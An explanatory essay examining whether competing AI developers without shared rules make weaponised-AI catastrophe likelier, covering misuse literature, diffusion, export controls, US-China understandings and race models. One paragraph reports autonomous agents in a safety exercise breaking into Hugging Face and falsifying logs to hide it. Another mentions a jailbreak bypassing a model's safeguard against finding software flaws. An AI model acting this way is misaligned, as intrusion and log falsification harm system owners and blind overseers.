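# Fragmented AI development without common rules and the risk of catastrophe from weaponised AI

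## What does the claim say?

In fragmented AI development, several competing states and companies build advanced artificial intelligence under no common authority. Critics argue that this raises the chance of a catastrophe from weaponised AI, meaning AI that people deliberately use to cause harm, whether in cyber or biological attacks, autonomous weapons or military command. The argument has six steps, and each depends on one or more open questions.

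1. Rivals build advanced AI without common guardrails, which are safety rules that they share, binding or voluntary. (How widely is AI capability spread, and which rules do its builders share?)
2. Rivalry makes them less careful, because a developer who stops to test loses ground to one who does not. (Does competition without shared rules make developers less careful?)
3. The capability reaches more hands. This spread, called diffusion, happens through copying, theft and the release of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. (How widely is AI capability spread?)
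4. People can use some of that capability for mass harm. (Could wider access to AI let small groups make biological weapons?)
5. Neither deterrence nor defence contains the danger. (Who gains when attackers and defenders have the same AI? Does nuclear deterrence still prevent war when several states have military AI? Can states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI?)
6. Catastrophe therefore becomes more likely. (Would it be safer if one country or a few companies controlled advanced AI? Can common rules be verified, and would they lower the risk?)

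Carelessness and diffusion are separate routes to the same danger, since thieves can steal a model from a careful developer, and a reckless developer can do harm with a system that nobody else ever gets. The argument therefore still holds if rivalry has no effect on care, but it fails if deterrence and defence reliably work. In the conclusion, "more likely" has to mean more likely than under some other arrangement, and there are at least two candidates: a world of rivals who keep common rules, and a world in which one developer is so far ahead that the rivalry is over. Someone could consistently think fragmentation is worse than the first and better than the second.

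### Catastrophe, defence and deterrence

A global catastrophe is harm on the scale of millions of deaths or more, from which humanity could recover. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Writers set different thresholds for a global catastrophe. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people.

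The offence-defence balance is how much attackers gain from a technology compared with defenders. For example, software that finds flaws in other software helps attackers exploit those flaws and defenders fix them, and the balance depends on which side can act first.

On the standard account of deterrence, an attacker holds back when the expected harm from retaliation (its probability times its severity) exceeds the expected gain from attacking (the probability of success times the value of succeeding). Deterrence by punishment increases the expected harm by threatening retaliation, and deterrence by denial reduces the expected gain by making the attack unlikely to succeed. Punishment works only if the attacker can be identified and has something to lose, but denial requires neither. A recent proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would extend deterrence to AI itself, with states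 threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance.

Between nuclear powers, punishment depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. If each side has it, this can create strategic stability, in which no nuclear power gains by striking first, even in a crisis.

### Where the argument comes from

The part about misuse took shape in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a report by 26 researchers from universities, companies and policy institutes. The researchers started from several properties of AI systems. People can use them for good or harm. Once trained, the systems often do a task more cheaply than a person could, and their owner can do more of it just by adding computing power. They also spread quickly, since other groups were reproducing many new algorithms within days or weeks. The researchers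 therefore expected existing threats to grow, new ones to appear, and the typical attack to become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace.

Their main example was spear phishing, a fraud in which an attacker studies a victim and then writes as a friend or colleague. This used to take skilled labour, so criminals had to choose between a few good attempts and many crude ones. Automation reduces that trade-off, and the attacker may no longer need to speak the victim's language.

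Brundage and colleagues deliberately excluded races to the bottom on safety and conflicts that spiral out of control through ever-faster autonomous weapons. They considered both threats real and urgent but beyond their scope. The claim about fragmented development links these two threats to misuse, so evidence for any one of the three is not yet evidence that they are connected.

Nick Bostrom put the worry in a more general form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. None so far has been black, which would mean a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals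 or small groups from breaking the law, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake, and motives vary widely, with a few people (the "apocalyptic residual") willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he meant something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

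He sorted the possible vulnerabilities into types, and two of them matter most here.

In Type-1, destruction becomes easy for small groups. Bostrom imagined a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The more destructive a weapon is, the less easy it has to be to make for civilisation to be at risk. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years. Threats of punishment do little in such a world, even if the police catch every culprit, because the culprits are willing to be punished.

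In Type-2a, a few powerful actors already have the means to cause devastation, and ordinary motives push them to use it. Bostrom's example is a nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had a reasonably secure second-strike capability, especially because an attacker could not find their missile submarines. Suppose some technology had made the submarines easy to track. Whoever struck first would then have survived more or less intact. Both sides would have known this, and the fear of being attacked first could have been enough to start a war.

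Type-2a also includes careless racing, in which rivalry leads people to risk a disaster that none of them wants. In 1942 scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they ruled this out by calculation. Bostrom asked what they would have done if the calculations had left a 1% chance, more certainty had required ten more years of study, and Germany might have been building its own bomb. They might well have gone ahead.

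His remaining types are Type-2b, where the small acts of many people add up to damage, as in a worse form of global warming, and Type-0, where even well-coordinated actors would have missed a hidden danger.

Bostrom called the hypothesis an open question, though he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The claim about AI is weaker than his because it requires only a rise in risk, not near-certain devastation. Its remedy is also much more limited than Bostrom's general one, which was very intensive surveillance and strong global governance. Common guardrails among AI developers would fill part of the gap in governance between states, but they would not give any state the power to stop a lone attacker who needs no help from a frontier laboratory.

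### Why the number of actors matters

Suppose that N actors each have the same yearly chance p of causing a catastrophe, and that they act independently. The chance that all of them refrain for a year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does not is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If five actors each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the total risk is about 0.5% a year. With five hundred actors, it is about 39%. Over a decade, the risks rise to roughly 5% and 99%.

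John Sotos, a physician and military officer, used this model in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) to estimate how long a civilisation lasts once many of its members can end it. The median is about 0.7/(N × p) years, where N is the number of people with that ability and p is the chance per year that any one of them uses it. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) gives the example of 3,000 biologists who each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of collapsing civilisation. The median is then 231 years, and with 30,000 biologists it falls to 23. If the ability spreads so that the number of capable actors grows by 1% a year, a median of 600 years shrinks to about 190.

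The formula is correct, but its inputs are very uncertain. For nuclear weapons, Sotos put N at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. Nine states have such weapons, but he counted only those able to end civilisation with them. For biology, he used a literature search, which found some 180,000 people who had each published at least five papers on genetic techniques. He took them as a stand-in for those who could exploit a dangerous technique that nobody has yet described. If p is one in a million for each of them, the median is under four years. No one can measure p, and making it a hundred times smaller raises the median to nearly four centuries.

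Actors also differ in how dangerous they are. Sotos counted an actor three times as dangerous as the rest as three actors, an approximation that holds while no single p exceeds about 0.1. By the same rule, one actor with a 5% yearly chance counts as much as 50,000 actors with a one-in-a-million chance each. Having fewer actors is therefore not always safer. A single dominant power with a 10% yearly chance of doing something terrible, and no rival able to check it, is slightly worse than a hundred powers with a 0.1% chance each.

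The assumption that actors behave independently also fails. Adding actors changes the risk little if they would all attack only in the same rare crisis, so the formula can overstate the danger. It can also understate it, because one attack may provoke retaliation or inspire imitators. The value of p also isn't fixed, since credible threats lower it for states. Good defences reduce N, because someone whose pathogen can be stopped by a ready vaccine can no longer cause the catastrophe. How much the third step of the argument matters therefore depends largely on the fifth, about deterrence and defence.

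### Catastrophic but not existential

Humanity could recover from most of the weapons catastrophes that fit the argument. Extinction requires killing everyone, and people are numerous, scattered and adaptable. Michael Vermeer's team at the research institute RAND tried to work out how an AI could wipe out humanity. He writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. He adds that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

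The team did not rule out extinction. It judged that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality, though the attacker would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. A few hundred megatons of certain potent greenhouse gases could also make the planet uninhabitable. Vermeer listed what an AI would need to succeed: the aim of causing extinction, control of the key physical systems, the ability to win human help and hide its actions, and the capacity to keep operating after society had collapsed. Human attackers would need much the same, and very few want to cause extinction. States that start wars generally want to survive them. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, objects that a future advanced AI would not be confined to the three routes RAND studied (nuclear war, pathogens and climate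 change). The objection is fair if the attacker is an AI far more capable than people, but weaker if humans are using AI to improve weapons they already understand.

Besides extinction, Grey and Segerie count the permanent disempowerment of humanity and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as existential outcomes. A war that killed millions, but not everyone, would therefore be existential if its winner, or an AI system beyond human control, could hold power permanently. Fragmentation might prevent that outcome by keeping several powers in existence, or lead to it if one of them wins the race.

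### How experts rate the risks

The most direct evidence of expert opinion is a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* and ran three rounds between September and November 2025, with 214 people completing all three. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to 2030. They did this twice, once assuming that existing practices continue and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

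| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm if existing practices continue (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

These estimates are startlingly high for a five-year period, in good part because of how "catastrophic" was defined. It meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. A cyberattack that killed nobody would qualify if its losses exceeded $100 billion. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for far worse events, and one tournament set the threshold at 800 million deaths. The choice of respondents also matters. Saeri and colleagues note that subject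 experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do, and that volunteers for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The groups were also small, with 84 participants claiming expertise in weapons and cyberattacks and 68 in competitive dynamics.

Adding the four figures would be a mistake because the categories overlap (an AI that helps to make a bioweapon belongs in two of them), the outcomes are probably correlated, and the experts were not asked for a joint probability. They were also not asked whether competition raises the risk from weapons, a link on which the argument depends. They rated each danger separately, and they put the concentration of power at nearly the same level as weapons and cyberattacks.

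The figure for competitive dynamics fell by the largest proportion when the experts assumed some mitigation, from 16.6% to 7%. This might mean they think races are easier to control than weapons, but it is hard to be sure. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic" measures brief, so different experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

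## How widely is AI capability spread, and which rules do its builders share?

The argument starts from two factual premises, that rivals are building advanced AI without common guardrails and that the capability is spreading. How widely it has spread depends largely on what counts as the capability. Very few organisations can build a model at the frontier, the most advanced level anyone has reached. More can build one that matches the frontier of some months ago, and almost anyone can use one.

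### The builders

The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest publicly available models. Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI compete with them, and Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train AI models. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released.

China has the other large group of builders, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. They have released many of their best models with open weights, and the Chinese government uses this openness to win goodwill abroad. In July 2026, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries and no major Western democracy (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). China presented it to the developing world as a way to share AI and keep a few American companies from dominating it.

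No country outside the United States and China has a model among the very best. Most other governments want a national developer or, failing that, a secure supply from a foreign one. Europe's best-known developer is the French company Mistral. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) asks whether Mistral could rescue Europe's threatened "AI sovereignty", its ability to manage without foreign suppliers. Other states have joined the American-led *Pax Silica Declaration*, a joint commitment to reliable supply chains for AI, from energy to critical minerals.

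AI development is fragmented, but at the frontier it involves two countries and perhaps ten developers. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, argues that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to *US, China plan AI incident channel* by Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster. The small gap makes restraint harder, because neither side has a reason to think the race is over. President Trump has described the race as having a winner, a loser and probably no second place.

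The simple formula for the risk from N independent actors therefore needs two values of N. If a developer causes the catastrophe with its own newest system, N is about ten. If a user causes it, N could be thousands or millions, depending on how quickly frontier capabilities spread to everyone else.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single index of capability. In January 2026 it found that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so open models are at least as far behind the frontier as China's leading labs, and in December 2026 these models are still some months behind.

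Estimates of how many months one model lags behind another compare only released models, and the leading companies hold stronger ones back. A general index may also miss the skills that matter for weapons, in which a model could lag by more or less than the estimate.

A model also doesn't have to be the best to be dangerous. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads Washington's talks with Beijing on AI, said in November 2026 that attackers were already using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He was arguing for a continued American lead, so he was not a neutral source. But his claim is plausible, since an attacker may well prefer a slightly weaker model that runs privately and never refuses a request.

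### How capability spreads

AI capability spreads most widely through open release. Once a model's weights are public, its developer cannot see what people do with it, turn down requests or switch it off, and users can retrain it to remove its refusals. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, an economic study of racing between AI labs, Gan (2026) points out that open releases usually come late and that labs keep some of their research private. Open release therefore gives everyone permanent access to capabilities that were recently at the frontier.

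Falling costs spread AI capability even if nobody publishes or copies a model. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 in a year, $59 in two years and less than $5 in three. If a model is closed, people can use it only through the developer's own service, so the developer still sees their requests and can refuse them. Low cost is therefore most worrying when a model's weights are open, because a small group can then afford many attempts with nobody watching. However, computing is only one of an attacker's expenses, and cheaper models do not reduce the cost of a laboratory or a missile.

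In distillation, a developer puts a very large number of questions to a rival's stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The rival has already paid for the research, and the imitator needs only a customer account, or many accounts under false names. The copy is usually less capable than the original. It may also be less cautious, because the imitator chooses which answers to train on. The Business Times reported in November 2026 that a crackdown on distillation, together with curbs on chips, threatened Chinese model development. Such a crackdown has limits, because a company that sells answers to the public will struggle to tell an imitator from a heavy user.

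A model's weights are a file, so an insider or hacker who steals a copy immediately has the whole model that its owner spent years and billions of dollars producing. Because the largest models need expensive hardware to run, the most likely thief is a state or someone who can sell to one.

AI may make break-ins easier. During a safety exercise in 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open models. They then falsified logs to hide their activity, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Nobody had sent them to steal a rival's weights, but the episode suggests that capable agents can get into an AI company's systems.

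Finally, a company that cannot buy advanced chips can rent them. The chips stay in a data centre in a country where they are legal, and the customer trains or runs models on them over the internet. An export rule that covers only the hardware does not stop this. Chinese labs have used Nvidia chips in overseas data centres this way.

### What slows the spread

American chip controls are the main limit on the spread of AI capability. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy is the second-tier H200, and only with a licence. Bessent said that China was ordering few of them while it tried to build its own, and that it was probably many years behind in chips. Chinese models are only months behind, which suggests that a lag in chips does not produce an equal lag in capability, at least while labs can rent chips, distil rivals' models and use their hardware more efficiently.

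The United States moved to restrict Chinese companies' renting of computing power on 19 November 2026, when an interim Commerce Department rule took effect. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains that the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

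The Business Times cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, a leading Chinese lab, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. But enforcement is a weak point. Bessent publicly faulted the Commerce Department for leaving the company Megaspeed off its trade blacklist. Mint reports that Megaspeed has ties to an executive under US government investigation for possible chip smuggling.

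Chip controls also slow the training of new models much more than the use of existing ones. Training a frontier model takes an enormous cluster of chips, but a small group can run many open models on hardware it buys or rents legally. The controls target China, so they do almost nothing to hinder a terrorist cell in a country that the United States does not restrict.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed controls on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, AsiaOne reported. But the draft would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, simplify licensing for open-source exports, and leave out access through websites, apps and programming interfaces.

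The most drastic restriction so far came on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

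Anthropic believed the government was worried about a jailbreak that could bypass the safeguard stopping Fable 5 from finding weaknesses in software. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports Anthropic's objection that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, and that this did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Days earlier, the company had called for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks. The interruption was temporary, and in November Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.2, for general use.

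That order took effect because one company held the only copies of the models and could switch them off. Nobody could have carried out such an order against an open-weight model. If open models stay about seven months behind, the public will be able to download a model as capable as Fable 5 in early 2027. In that case, restricting a closed model gives defenders months to prepare, and the value of the restriction depends on how they use that time.

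Each government imposes its own measures, so none of these is a common rule. The American ones are meant partly to preserve a US lead, and they may make shared rules harder to agree on.

American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI. According to four attendees cited in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed the worry about runaway systems as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time of the meeting, told the newspaper that the Chinese naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. In September 2026, the foreign minister of Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organisation, made a similar complaint to the UN Security Council, warning against using safety as a reason to deny others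 technology.

### The rules that rivals share

"Superintelligence" usually means AI far beyond human ability, but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general. An executive order of 29 September 2026 made this usage official. The "super intelligence" agreements below are therefore about AI of every kind.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What they undertook | Enforcement |
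|---|---|---|---|
| Peru understanding, November 2024 | United States, China | To keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons | None |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | United States, China | To hold talks and set up a channel for AI incidents | None |
| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Six American companies | To set up internal controls, internal checks, outside audits and board oversight | No penalties |
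| Shenzhen understanding, 19 November 2026 | United States, China | To keep humans involved in major military actions | None, and no written text |
| Geneva mandate, 21 November 2026 | Parties to a UN weapons convention | To work out an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons within two years | Nothing yet to enforce |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Companies that offer AI in the European Union | To assess and reduce the serious risks of their most capable models, among other duties | Fines |

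**The dialogue and the incident channel.** Contact between Washington and Beijing resumed in 2026, largely because the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed both governments. In September, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York for what China's commerce ministry called the first dialogue on AI. The presidents confirmed the arrangement at a summit in Washington a few days later.

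ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the relevant passages from both governments, which match closely. The two countries will exchange views on risks and benefits, hold another exchange by or in November, and set up a bilateral channel for AI incidents. Neither passage defines an incident or gives a deadline for reporting one. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, although the Chinese account of it gave little detail.

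In early November Bessent described a more ambitious agenda. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. But sharing practices does not oblige either side to adopt them.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its main AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and would probably need to assign technical staff. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute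 in Washington, expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI. A government has good reason to report an accident that its rival might mistake for an attack, but no reason to report an attack it ordered. So the channel could help prevent a war nobody wants, but it would hardly restrain a state that has decided to use AI as a weapon.

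Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. China's official news agency, Xinhua, gave a more general account. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes it as reporting that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

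Even Bessent's accounts of the understanding differ. In one, humans take part in any military decision that AI makes, while in another, a human must be involved in launching any major military operation. Under the narrower wording, an officer could approve an operation in the morning and let software choose every target for the rest of the day. Nobody has defined "major" or "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington research institute, supports the idea of the understanding but told VOA that, without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He added that China's armed forces want AI because it speeds up decisions.

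The 2024 Peru understanding is narrower and somewhat clearer because it concerns only nuclear weapons. Like the Shenzhen understanding, it covers only two countries, so it leaves out Russia and the six other nuclear powers.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a UN treaty that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate arms, and its parties include the United States, China and Russia. The parties had discussed lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, for more than ten years. On 21 November 2026, their review conference in Geneva gave a group of government experts two years to work out an instrument and recommend its legal nature. The experts may recommend a binding protocol but have no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

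Anews, a Turkish news outlet, reports that the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". She also acknowledged that the UN secretary-general had wanted a finished, binding instrument by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate, which 163 states had called for in a UN committee the month before. The disagreement is about pace, and the decision places no limits on anyone for the next two years. The parties decide by consensus, so a treaty that any major military power rejects would have to be negotiated elsewhere, and the states whose weapons matter most would probably not join it.

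**The White House Accord** is the only one of the 2026 agreements that AI developers signed. Its full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and it fits on one page. Trump signed it on 29 September with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

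Under the accord quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company undertakes to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) during training and after release, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Each also undertakes to keep its models from hacking into systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent board committee receives the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The signatories will also meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

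On paper, the accord covers several of the dangers that concern critics of fragmented development, and most frontier AI development in the United States. But the companies have so far agreed on a form of supervision without settling its content. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord has no common auditor or single method of testing, so two companies could both comply while holding their models to quite different standards. Gan adds that it sets no penalties, puts no limit on how fast the companies develop AI, and does not require them to publish their audit results. Outsiders would therefore find it hard to tell whether a company had complied.

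Mascellino (2026) confirms in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though its text allows that laws might follow. Trump called it "morally binding". A moral obligation depends largely on the people who accepted it, and one of the six, Huang, stepped down from Nvidia less than two months later.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists people who attended the White House meeting without signing the accord, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD. No Chinese developer signed, so the accord does not cover the makers of the best open-weight models. The industry largely wrote these rules itself. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, describes reports that Zuckerberg suggested the idea at a state dinner for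 Xi and then drafted the text himself.

The United States has other rules for frontier models, but Nolan reports that they are private and that smaller labs are unhappy about this. In August 2026 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about how the government regulates such models. Secret rules may still make the companies that know them more careful, but rivals who cannot see the rules have no reason to match them.

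The EU AI Act is the clearest exception to the pattern of voluntary rules. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the European Union, including American and Chinese developers, and it provides for fines. But it exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and it can do little about someone outside Europe who downloads a model and alters it.

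### How accurate is "without common guardrails"?

The United States and China share no binding rule about how anyone develops, releases or uses advanced AI for harmful purposes, beyond the ordinary law that already forbids the harm. That is a fairer description than "without common rules", which is false if taken literally. Trump was referring to the ordinary law when he wrote in September, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). He had a point, because hacking and making biological weapons are serious crimes almost everywhere, but prosecutors act after the event, and the most dangerous people in Bostrom's scenarios do not mind being caught.

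The gaps are also uneven. Diplomats have focused most on nuclear command and autonomous weapons, where they have reached two loose understandings and a mandate to keep working. Cyber and biological misuse are covered by the White House Accord, which applies to six companies in one country, and by the European law. The main rivals share no rule on releasing open weights, the channel through which dangerous capability is most likely to reach small groups.

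Checks on compliance are even rarer. The auditors under the White House Accord will examine real systems, but their findings can stay private. Neither Washington nor Beijing has agreed to let the other inspect anything, and it is hard to see how an inspector would establish that a human had been "involved" in a decision.

Recent progress gives some reason for optimism. At the start of 2026 the two governments had no regular discussions about AI risk, and by the end of November they had a dialogue, a planned incident channel and an understanding about military use. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a research institute in Beijing, sees the attention to working-level contacts and crisis management as an attempt to make stability outlast the personal warmth between the two presidents. McGuire is less hopeful and suspects that September's limited results may already be close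 to the most the relationship will allow.

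## Does competition without shared rules make developers less careful?

Since no rule binds both American and Chinese developers, each company largely decides for itself how careful to be. It can test whether a model would help someone build a weapon, train the model to refuse, protect the weights from theft, and delay release until it has done all this. Each precaution takes time or money that a rival may be spending on getting ahead. The second step of the argument is that developers will therefore take fewer precautions than they would like.

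Most of the work on this question is game theory. It usually deals with a different disaster, an AI that escapes its developer's control, but the same reasoning applies to misuse wherever precautions slow a developer down.

### A race in which caution costs time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that much of the later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

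A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins with an AI that works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success no better than a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − d. Winning that way is worth just under s − d to the runner-up, since that is the chance that its own AI will work. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore undercuts the leader if

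s − d > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > d/e.

So a leader with a lead of d can choose a safety level of d/e (or 1, if d is at least as large as e) and still win. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, its safety level is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. With the same lead and e = 0.5, its safety level is 0.4. The leader would prefer to be more careful, but then the team behind it would find it worthwhile to take a bigger risk. Only a long lead removes this pressure to cut safety, which is one argument for letting one side win the race outright.

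More teams usually means a smaller lead. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected gap between the best two of n teams is 1/(n + 1). When hostility (e), or how badly each team would take losing, is 1, average safety equals that expected gap. It therefore falls from 1/3 with two teams to 1/6 with five, and the chance of disaster rises from 67% to 83%. At e = 0.5, the chance of disaster under the formula of Armstrong and colleagues is 42% for two teams and 67% for five. Halving the hostility among five teams therefore reduces the risk about as much as cutting their number to two. In this model, hostility matters just as much as the number of teams, although critics of fragmented development tend to stress the number.

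Changing the prize can have the same effect as reducing enmity between teams. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added a pledge by every team to give away part of its winnings. If the winner gives half to causes that all the teams value as highly as their own success, enmity in effect halves, and the leader in the example above raises its safety level from 0.2 to 0.4. Teams gain most from such a pledge when the race is most dangerous. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with that much money and power might be able to break its pledge.

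The percentages depend on how much speed a team gains by cutting corners, so they are not forecasts. The model expresses this gain through the range of capabilities. If that range is wide, skill mostly decides the race and cutting corners helps little. The model also has one race, one winner and one decision about safety, whereas real AI companies release a new system every few months and keep overtaking one another. A company that loses one round can still make money in the next, so its real enmity is probably well below 1. Enmity may be higher between governments that expect the winner to dominate the loser militarily.

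### Knowing how close the rival is

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. They solved the model for three cases. Their formulas give these chances of disaster at e = 1:

| Teams and range of capabilities | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
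| Two teams, 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, 0 to 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, 0 to 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows neither its own strength nor its rivals' can slightly improve its chance of winning by cutting precautions slightly. But if it knows that a rival is just behind, the same small cut can decide the race, so making every team's strength public is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close. If each team knows only its own strength, weak teams take the risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too.

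In this model, disaster is always least likely when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, but it is not always most likely when all capabilities are public. With two teams, e = 0.5 and capabilities from 0 to 1, the chance of disaster is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if all capabilities are public.

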